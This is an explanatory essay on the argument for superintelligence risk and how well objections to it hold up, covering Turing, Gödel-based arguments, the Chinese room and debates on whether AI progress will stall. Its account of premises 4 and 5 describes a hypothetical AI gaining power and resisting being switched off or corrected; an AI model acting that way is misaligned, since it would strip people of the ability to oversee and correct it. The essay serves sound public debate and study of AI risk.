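# Common objections to superintelligence risk, and how well they hold up

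## What is the argument for superintelligence risk?

Superintelligence risk is the possibility that people will build artificial intelligence far more capable than themselves and then permanently lose control of it. In the worst case, everyone dies. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer, and people have always objected to it, for example by arguing that no machine could be that intelligent or that someone would simply turn it off. Most objections dispute one step of a longer argument, so they are hard to judge without knowing the whole argument.

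The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, including scientific creativity, strategic planning and social skill. Stockfish, the leading chess program, beats every human player but is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess. A system that could do any office job as well as a competent person, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would not qualify either.

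Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as a threat of premature extinction for the intelligent life that began on Earth, or of permanent and drastic damage to what that life could become. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so she treats early extinction as the catastrophe. The damage must also be permanent. A plague that killed a third of humanity but let the survivors rebuild would not count, while a future in which people lived forever under the control of machines they had never chosen to obey might. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential"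 interchangeably, and they propose to reserve "existential" for extinction. The wider definition is more useful here because several versions of the argument end with people alive but powerless.

### From Turing to "everyone dies"

Alan Turing raised the worry in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He supposed that thinking machines were possible, thought they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and concluded that people would at some stage have "to expect the machines to take control".

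The best-known mechanism is the "intelligence explosion", proposed by the British statistician I. J. Good. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, traces the idea to 1959, though Good's famous statement of it dates from 1965. In passages collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, Good says human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thinks it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000, which did not happen. But he made a good outcome conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and most of the later literature is about that condition.

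Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the argument in the 2000s at the Singularity Institute, a research group he co-founded that is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In an early statement, the institute dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction and saw the danger in an AI's indifference to people, who need scarce resources to survive that the AI might use for something else. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much wider public in 2014. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that the book was the best thing he had read on the risks of AI.

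Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) give the bleakest statement of the argument in their bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, and Soares is its president. They write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They want an international treaty to stop its development.

### The steps

In this argument, an AI has a goal if it keeps steering towards some result and changes its plans when something gets in the way. This needn't be a claim about the AI's inner life. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction for newcomers, gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which finds another line of attack when one is blocked and plays just as hard if its opponent appeals to fairness.

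An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps with something else. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes someone who wants to travel to New York and so buys a flight, checks when it leaves and gets up early to pack. Suppose the traveller's final goal is to see a sister. Buying the ticket and getting up early are instrumental, so if the airline cancels the flight, the traveller will give up on the ticket and look up trains.

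With that in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. People can build AI that far exceeds them at nearly every mental task.
2. They may do so soon.
3. Its final goals need not be the ones they meant it to have.
4. Most final goals would give it reasons to gain power and to resist correction.
5. People could not then stop it.

If all five hold, humanity could lose its future to a system that has no particular use for human beings.

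Premise 1 rests on the idea that the human brain is not the upper limit on intelligence. As Carlsmith notes, a brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, and computers have neither limit. Premise 2 is the one that makes the risk urgent, since the danger could be real but far off. In 2025, MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be "moderately surprised" if it took two decades.

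Premise 3 combines two claims. The first, which *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. The second claim is about engineering. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that modern AI systems will end up with the goals their engineers had in mind, because these systems are "grown, not crafted". Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Evolution, similarly, selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced people who crave ice cream. A critic can consistently accept the first claim and reject the second, or think that engineers will learn to do better in time.

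Premise 4 introduces instrumental goals. An agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it stays in operation, keeps that goal, and has plenty of resources. Agents with very different final goals would therefore share some instrumental ones, a pattern Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. In MIRI's illustration, an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill has the same reason to get round a person in its path as to get round a wall. A person trying to switch the AI off would also be an obstacle to its goal.

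Premise 5 is the step at which intelligence has to turn into power, and many people who accept the other four premises do not accept this one. MIRI asks the reader to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and who think ten thousand times faster than anyone else. Each week would give them about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI concedes that they would still have to wait for their experiments, but expects them to find ways of needing fewer.

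Other writers divide the argument differently. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) uses two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each story where people survive, one of these premises is false. Carlsmith uses six premises, including one that the list above takes for granted, that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. MIRI's list has no premise about timing and gives goal-directed behaviour its own heading. Its wording is also much stronger, which matters a lot for the argument. Premise 3 is that an AI's goals *need not* be the intended ones, while MIRI claims that a superintelligence is *very likely* to pursue the wrong ones.

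### Where the objections land

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) groups the objections by subject, such as ethics, bias and technical issues. Grouping them by which step of the argument they deny is more useful for judging them, and this is roughly how *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, arranges its long list.

| Objection | Premise it denies | What would have to be true |
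|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI is impossible | 1 | Brains do something no machine can match, or intelligence tops out near the human level |
| Progress will stall, or it is all too far off | 2 | Present methods run out well short of superintelligence |
| A smarter AI would be more moral | 3 | High intelligence brings good goals with it |
| It would understand what we meant | 3 | A system that understands human values also acts on them |
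| A machine has no reason to want power | 4 | Capable AI can pursue most goals without gaining power over people |
| We could keep it in a box | 5 | The box holds against an occupant much cleverer than its builders |
| We could switch it off | 4 and 5 | The AI doesn't resist, or it resists and fails |
| The worry is hype, or a distraction | None | Someone profits from the fear, or present harms deserve the attention more |

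Unlike the others, the objection in the last row bears on whom to trust and what to work on first. All five premises could be true even if a company spread fear of superintelligence to impress investors. A small group of people accept every step but deny that the outcome would be bad, because they think machines might make worthier inhabitants of the universe than we do. They are disputing Carlsmith's sixth premise.

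Another objection, which doesn't fit in the table, is that the conclusion may not follow from the premises even if they are all true. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a post by a co-author of a paper in the philosophy journal *Ratio*, raises this possibility.

### False, unproven or unlikely

Two people can both reject premise 4 and be saying quite different things. Someone who shows that a premise is false has finished with this argument. If thought really did require an immaterial soul that no machine could have, premise 1 would fail and nobody would need to discuss off switches. (Other dangers from AI would remain. A terrorist who uses a modest AI system to design a pathogen needs none of the five premises.)

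A more common objection is that nobody has established the premise. Thorstad (2026) argues this carefully in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank given the chance to get away with it, since people have other values that hold them back. So defenders of the argument have to show that an AI would pursue power to the point of catastrophe, not just that power would be useful to it. Thorstad finds that their leading arguments don't show this, though the premise might still be true.

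The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a blunter version of the complaint. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs him as holding that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof and that untestable claims are not science. In this reconstruction, he also says the argument contradicts itself by imagining an AI able to destroy the world yet dim enough to be derailed by a software bug or blind rule-following. This second objection fails because premise 3 doesn't require the AI to be dim. Stockfish has no goal beyond winning at chess, and that doesn't make it bad at chess. The demand for proof is harder to dismiss, and its force depends on what it is applied to.

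Bostrom compares the risk from superintelligence to standing outside a cave that may contain a hungry lion. If you can't tell whether the lion is there, the cave is unsafe for you, even if it is in fact empty. By the same reasoning, a lack of proof that superintelligence is dangerous doesn't make it safe. A sceptic can fairly reply that we know lions exist, while nobody has yet met a superintelligence. The two disagree about how likely the danger is when there is no proof, and ignorance doesn't settle that for either of them. MIRI warns against reasoning that a lottery ticket must have a 50 percent chance because it either wins or loses, and that warning applies to pessimists as well.

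An objector can also assign probabilities to the premises. Suppose a reader gives each of the five an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold. Multiplying them gives about 33 percent. If a good objection persuades the reader to cut one premise from 80 percent to 20, the total drops to about 8 percent, which is much lower but still not safe. Carlsmith used this method and estimated a roughly 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070. A year later he raised the figure to more than 10 percent, and he called the original estimate "highly-unstable". An estimate made this way will be too high if the premises leave out some way people might survive, and it will understate the danger from AI as a whole if they leave out other routes to disaster.

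A figure like Carlsmith's is enough to make a case for *risk*. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so even a 1 percent chance of killing them all amounts to 83 million deaths in expectation. Bostrom also counts the people who might live in the future if humanity survives, at least 10<sup>16</sup> of them on a conservative estimate, so cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. Many philosophers refuse to count merely possible people like this, but they can reject Bostrom's calculation and still accept the first one, which counts only people alive today.

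The claim that everyone *will* die requires far more certainty. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not step in. To get 90 percent out of five steps, each has to be about 98 percent certain. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a conditional claim, so doubts about premises 1 and 2 don't affect it. But the other three premises have to be close to certain, so showing that even one of them is unproven seriously weakens the claim. Kraus (2025) raises this kind of objection to the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, arguing that nobody yet knows how hard it is to give a superintelligent system the intended goals, whether a system with the wrong goals would win, or how people will have prepared before it arrives. Kraus concludes that the book's thesis is unproven, but adds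 that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

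## Is superhuman AI impossible?

Premise 1 of the argument was that people can build AI that far exceeds them at nearly every mental task. If that is impossible in principle, nobody will ever have to control a superintelligence. This objection is the most ambitious, because it has to rule out every machine that anyone might design, including ones that work nothing like today's. Many arguments try to show that a machine could never have some human quality, such as a soul or a sense of humour. They count against the risk only if a machine without that quality would also be unable to outthink people.

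### Turing's nine objections

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) answers nine arguments against thinking machines, including most of those people raise today. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a test, the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of getting it right after five minutes.

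| Objection | Turing's reply |
|---|---|
| Only an immortal soul can think, and God gives souls only to people | An all-powerful God could give a soul to an elephant, or to a machine |
| Thinking machines would be too dreadful, so let us hope they are impossible | People who believe this need consolation, not a refutation |
| Mathematical logic sets limits on what machines can do | Nobody has shown that people escape such limits |
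| A machine could not feel anything | We cannot check other people's feelings directly either, and we politely assume that they think |
| A machine could never be kind, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream | People are generalising from the crude machines they have seen |
| A machine can only do what we order it to do | Machines often surprise their makers, and a machine could learn |
| The nervous system is continuous, while digital computers work in discrete steps | A digital computer can imitate a continuous machine well enough to pass the test |
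| No set of rules covers everything a person might do | People may still obey laws of nature that nobody has discovered |
| Telepathy would help the interrogator spot the person | Put the contestants in a telepathy-proof room |

The last row reflects the list's age, as Turing believed that the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. The second row is hardly an argument, but he thought the feeling behind it affected most people who thought about the question. He expected it to be strongest in intellectuals, who value the power of thinking and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it.

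The sixth objection comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions to originate anything". People now make the same point by saying that a program only follows its programming. Turing replied that Lovelace was right about the evidence she had, but that it didn't support a general law about machines. The Engine was a universal computer, meaning that with enough memory and speed it could imitate any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, a large and fast enough Engine could too.

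Turing added that machines often surprised him, because he hadn't worked out all the consequences of how he had set them up. To show that even a small program can be hard to predict, he wrote one that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to study its replies and predict its answer to a new number.

Turing's proposal for a learning machine is a fair description of modern AI. He estimated that writing an adult mind by hand would take about sixty programmers fifty years, so he suggested writing a simple "child" program and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Such a machine can follow its programming exactly and still do things that its programmers neither foresaw nor know how to do themselves. The people who wrote Stockfish,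 for example, would lose to it at chess. The Lovelace objection therefore doesn't undermine premise 1, and Turing's answer to it makes premise 3 more worrying, because a teacher who can't see what is going on inside a machine can't easily check its goals.

### Gödel, Lucas and Penrose

The mathematical objection is harder to answer. It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements. For any formal system S that can handle basic arithmetic and is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation), Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "S cannot prove this statement". If S could prove G, then G would be false and S would contradict itself. Since S is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

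The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine.

1. A machine has a finite number of parts and can perform a finite number of kinds of operation, so we can represent its workings as a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, this system has a Gödel statement, which the machine cannot produce as a truth.
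3. A human being can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the statement is true.
4. So a human mind can do something that this machine cannot, and the same reasoning works against any other machine.

An engineer could add the missing statement to the machine's axioms, but Lucas argues that this would produce a different machine with its own Gödel statement. Even a machine that kept adding Gödel statements forever would have to follow some finite rule, and the enlarged system would have a Gödel statement too.

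The third step is the weak one. Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true *if* S is consistent, and his second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose your mind is a machine, and call its formal system H. To see that H's Gödel statement is true, you would have to know that H is consistent. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher David Chalmers points out that H might be as complex as the brain, and that there is no reason to believe people can determine whether every system they are given is consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that people might never understand their own system well enough to write down its Gödel statement. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help.

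People might also be inconsistent, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own Gödel statement, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Lucas answers that people drop a contradiction once they notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine would produce any statement at all. This reply covers only the contradictions people notice, and Lucas concedes that naive set theory, which had seemed like common sense, turned out to contain one and that arithmetic might conceivably do so too. In the end he holds that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all, but even if we do, that doesn't show that we are consistent.

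People seem to have similar blind spots. The philosopher Whiteley answered Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, while everyone else can see that it's true, but it would be odd to conclude from this that everyone else is more intelligent than Lucas.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in a more careful form in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the second, he assumes that mathematicians know their own methods to be sound, and derives a contradiction by also assuming that they are machines. Chalmers replies that the first assumption leads to a contradiction on its own, so the contradiction is no evidence that mathematicians aren't machines. Penrose also inferred that consciousness depends on quantum processes, and that explaining it may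 take a revolution in physics. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, reads him as allowing that thought may be some kind of computation that an ordinary computer can't perform. If so, engineers who understood the new physics might be able to build a machine that used it.

Even if Lucas were right about everything, it would have very little bearing on the risk from superintelligence. He accepts that machines may outdo people "in nearly all respects" and admits that the question they cannot answer is a "niggling" one. An AI that surpassed everyone at science, strategy and persuasion would count as a superintelligence even if it could never certify its own Gödel statement. AI systems have already proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Lucas also accepts that a sufficiently complex artefact might come to have a mind of its own.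 He would then refuse to call it a machine, but that would not make it any safer.

### The Chinese room

The fourth objection on Turing's list came from Geoffrey Jefferson, a surgeon, who said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet from thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", and the machine answers that it would scan, but nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that if the answers stayed that good, Jefferson would stop dismissing them as a trick.

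In a thought experiment from 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagines himself alone in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he looks up the symbols by their shapes and passes out the symbols the rules prescribe. The rulebook is so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running a program also just manipulates symbols according to rules, so Searle concludes that running the right program is not enough for understanding.

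Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The critics respond that a system Searle runs in his head might understand things that he doesn't.

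Philosophers still disagree about who is right, but premise 1 doesn't depend on the answer. The thought experiment only works if the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so Searle has to grant that a machine could perform that well. If people outside the room asked how to break into a bank's computers and used its correct answers to steal money, the bank would lose that money whether or not anything in the room understood the question.

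In a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Searle agreed that only behaviour matters if we want a computer to fly a plane or win at chess. But if we fear a machine with malicious motives, he argued, the motives have to be real, and an unconscious machine has none. This is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to hate us. In the argument for superintelligence risk, however, a "goal" is any result that a system keeps steering towards, and a heat-seeking missile steers towards an aircraft without malice. If Searle is right that computers cannot be conscious, the worst case is even worse, because the machines that replaced us would have no experiences and would be hard to see as worthy successors.

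### Can anyone model a mind?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and philosopher Barry Smith argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Human intelligence, they say, is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that would run on a computer. They conclude that, since computers can only run mathematical models, no computer will ever match human intelligence, let alone exceed it.

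They call a system complex if its parts keep changing one another and the ways in which they interact, and if what happens next depends on the system's history and surroundings. The solar system is simple in this sense, because a few bodies obey the same law all the time, and astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. A complex system never settles into a stable pattern of probabilities, which is a problem for machine learning because it relies on new cases resembling the examples it learned from. One of their main examples is conversation, in which every remark can change what the next one means. A few months before ChatGPT came out, they concluded that machines would never master it. They set the standard at something close to a full emulation of human intelligence, so fluent chatbots don't strictly refute them. But it has become hard to believe that a computer needs a model of the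 brain to converse.

Both of their premises have some merit. Nobody could write equations that predict what you will say next Tuesday, for example. But a machine can outperform a system without modelling it. Stockfish beats chess grandmasters, even though a grandmaster's brain is complex in exactly their sense and nobody has a mathematical model of it.

Landgrebe and Smith can reply, more convincingly, that chess has fixed rules and the world doesn't, so an AI that wanted to rule the world would have to model a complex system. But people have no such model either. They rely on rough predictions that are often wrong, and an AI would only have to make better ones.

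An imitation also does not have to be exact. Turing made this point about the differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would answer when asked for the value of pi, but it could answer 3.14 about half the time and 3.13 or 3.15 less often, and an interrogator would struggle to tell the two machines apart.

The limits on prediction are more relevant to premise 5. If nobody can forecast an economy or a war far ahead, a superintelligence would have trouble too, and some of its plans would fail. That might help people stop it, but doesn't show that no one can build it.

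### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive and computer scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept much of what Landgrebe and Smith deny. They assume that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person can exist. But they claim to prove that finding one by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the computation required quickly becomes infeasible as the problem gets larger. For instance, if every extra binary digit doubles the work, a problem 100 digits long takes about 10<sup>30</sup> steps. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years. They conclude that human-like AI is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades, and they call present systems "decoys".

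Their proof features a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data. Each item pairs a situation with something that a person might do in it, and the data contain no errors or bias. Ingenia's task is to find a program, no larger than some fixed size, that picks human-like behaviour in new situations. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The standard for success is very low:

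Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε

Here *s* is a situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, B<sub>s</sub> is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε is a small margin above it. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing works 5 percent of the time, and a program that managed 6 percent might pass. Ingenia only has to find such a program with some non-negligible probability. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that real engineers must face a problem at least as hard, because their data is messier and their standards are higher.

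The proof works by contradiction and relies on a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. You receive sample inputs, each labelled 0 or 1. You are guaranteed that either some small, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than chance, and you must determine which. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could give it Hirahara's samples, treating the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh samples. If the program did noticeably better than chance, you would know that a perfect one exists, and otherwise you would know that none does. Ingenia's method would then have solved an intractable problem quickly, so no such method can exist.

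Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, disputes the step that feeds Hirahara's samples to Ingenia's method. The method only had to learn human behaviour, but Hirahara's samples can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources unlike anything a person would do. A method could learn human behaviour very well and fail on those samples without contradiction. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn from *every* such source, which computer scientists had roughly known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is one particular source, and it has a great deal of structure that a learner can exploit, such as the fact that people playing chess make legal moves.

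To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in it with the labelling of photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection. The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to label them, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones, which is easy.

Someone might try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour includes the hard cases. For example, people can carry out encryption with pen and paper, and no learner could predict the result without the secret key. Guerzhoy replies that this failure isn't interesting, because other people couldn't predict the result either. A successful repair would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that a repair is impossible, or that learning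 to behave like a person is tractable. The rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the proof.

A repaired proof would still not refute premise 1, because Ingenia's task is to imitate people. If every human player would move a knight or a bishop in some chess position, and Stockfish finds a better move with a rook, Stockfish fails by the formula's standard. Van Rooij and colleagues may well be right that today's systems look human-like only in lax tests, but a superintelligence could be very unlike us.

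### The case that it is possible

None of this shows that premise 1 is true. The case for it starts with the brain, a physical object that evolution produced by trial and error, so we know matter can be arranged to think as well as a person. Guerzhoy argues from computational complexity that if no physical process can produce human-level users of language in a feasible amount of time, then either humanity is an exponentially unlikely fluke or most computer scientists are wrong to believe that certain problems are intractable.

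Human intelligence could have been a fluke. However rare intelligent life is, anyone who wonders about it must live on a planet where it arose, so our own existence doesn't show that it is common. Evolution also had billions of years and a whole planet to work with. The brain therefore proves that human-level intelligence is possible, but not that engineers can produce it, that a digital computer can run it, or that anything can exceed it.

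In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers uses "AI" for machines at the human level, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. He makes each claim on the condition that nothing gets in the way.

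Chalmers argues that people will eventually be able to build human-level AI because the brain is a machine that they will learn to emulate, and because engineers should be able to achieve what blind evolution did. Whether superhuman AI follows depends on how people make the first human-level AI. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve that method to produce superhuman intelligence. Engineers who have trained a working computer program, however, can give the next one more data or a better design. Chalmers expects the first AI to come from a method that can be extended like this.

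The third claim is Good's intelligence explosion, with AI+ as the first designer. Chalmers makes explicit what this requires, which is that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. A lot hangs on this. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the system that started the process. If the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, the whole process levels off at about 21 percent above the start. (These sums treat intelligence as a single quantity, which is itself open to dispute.)

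Chalmers lists diminishing returns of this kind among the obstacles to superintelligence. Intelligence might also have an upper limit, though he sees no reason to think that people are anywhere near it. Human-level designers might not be quite good enough to start the process, or the ability that grows might not improve other important abilities. People or the machines themselves might also decide not to go on, or a war or a shortage of resources might stop them. Chalmers has no knockdown argument against any of these obstacles, but he thinks the last group is the most likely to prevent superintelligence.

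Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the brain with computer hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres a second, and light in an optical cable travels more than a million times faster. The brain has just under 100 billion neurons, whereas engineers can keep adding parts to a computer until it fills a warehouse. They can also copy a program exactly, which no one can do with a person. The speed gap is much wider than it was in 1950, when Turing estimated that machine parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

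These figures do not mean a computer could think ten million times faster than a person, because the brain makes up for its slow parts by using them all at once. If every neuron fired at its maximum rate, the brain would produce about 20 trillion signals a second, 10,000 times the number of cycles a single 2-gigahertz processor completes in that time. But engineers can use many processors at once too. In 2020, Carlsmith estimated that 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second would probably be enough to match what the brain does, given the right software, and a single top-end AI chip now exceeds that.

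Given how neurons compare with computer hardware, the human brain is very unlikely to be the best thinking machine that physics allows. If someone wrote a program that reasoned as well and as fast as a person, running it on hardware a thousand times faster would let it do a year's worth of thinking in under nine hours, even without an intelligence explosion. But computers were already millions of times faster than neurons in 2000, when no program could hold a sensible conversation. Fast hardware is of little use without the right software, and the hardware figures don't show how long that software will take to find.

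## Will AI stop improving, or is superintelligence too far off to worry about?

Superintelligence might be possible but never arrive, or arrive so late that nobody alive today needs to think about it. Some critics argue that "smarter than human" doesn't describe anything an engineer could build. Others expect each improvement in AI to be harder to find than the last, or think the problem can wait. These objections mostly count against premise 2, that superintelligence may come soon, though a strong enough version would also refute premise 1.

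### Is intelligence one thing or many?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence is a mixture of many separate abilities, not a single scale on which people rank above mice and machines will soon rank above people. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do, and a pocket calculator beats any mathematician at long division. On this view, "smarter than humans" is meaningless unless it specifies which ability is being compared.

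In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, the philosopher Tim Crane argues that there is no such thing as superintelligence, because no single scale could rank people, machines and animals. He compares "intelligent" to "moral" and "rational", words people use to judge how well someone thinks or acts. Someone who is bad at mathematics may quickly understand other people, and we call that intelligence too.

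The critics are right that there is no agreed measure of intelligence. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy expert definitions of it, as Brock (2026) notes in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. But the argument for superintelligence risk doesn't need a measure. Bostrom defines superintelligence as much better performance than humans in virtually all domains, which can be judged one domain at a time. Similarly, an athlete who beats another in all ten events of a decathlon is the better decathlete, however the events are weighted.

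Kelly would answer that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. That is true of a Swiss army knife, but a general AI could use specialist tools, running Stockfish when it needed a chess move much as a person uses a calculator. Being worse than people at some tasks, such as judging wine, also wouldn't make an AI any safer if it beat everyone at science, strategy, persuasion and programming.

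François Chollet, an AI researcher who designed a well-known test of machine reasoning, made a mathematical version of the objection in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). According to the "no free lunch" theorem, any two problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Chollet inferred that no method is intelligent in general, and that the human brain is specialised for human problems. Yudkowsky replied later that year that the real world is not a random sample of possible problems. Most possible problems are noise with no pattern to find, but the real world has many patterns, and people use them better than chimpanzees do in everything from building shelters to treating disease. If the theorem showed that no AI could be more intelligent than us in general, it would also show that we can't be more intelligent than chimpanzees in general.

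### Pinker against Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued over the same question in the autumn of 2026. Alexander is a psychiatrist and a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario with an ending in which a superintelligence exterminates humanity in 2030. On 20 September he challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, where he called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and made his case in writing instead.

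He began by complaining that people who fear AI treat intelligence as an amount of power, which rises from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. He argued that any real intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that he needs nothing so grand. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to think it will do so just below the human level. He also revisits Pinker's earlier doubts. In 2022, GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone put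 down two and then added one. Alexander expected later versions to avoid such mistakes, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 got such sums right, and an OpenAI model just beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander's other reply draws on psychology, Pinker's own field. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the rest, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a number called *g*, the basis of IQ. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, in primates and across species. AI models also fit the pattern, since the ones that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in these tasks.

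In 2022, Pinker compared *g* to horsepower, which is a meaningful way to rank cars but doesn't explain how any car moves. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard (Robbins, 2026), reports that Pinker kept to this view in his November reply and again called intelligence a mechanism, not an elixir. He is probably right about that, but a ranking is enough for the risk argument, because a car with more horsepower still goes faster.

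A better reply for Pinker would be that each GPT model was built with more data and computing power than the one before, so even unrelated skills would have improved together. A fairer test would compare models of the same generation, built with similar resources. But the skills still improve, even if for separate reasons, so this reply would defend Pinker's view of intelligence without showing that the machines are any less capable.

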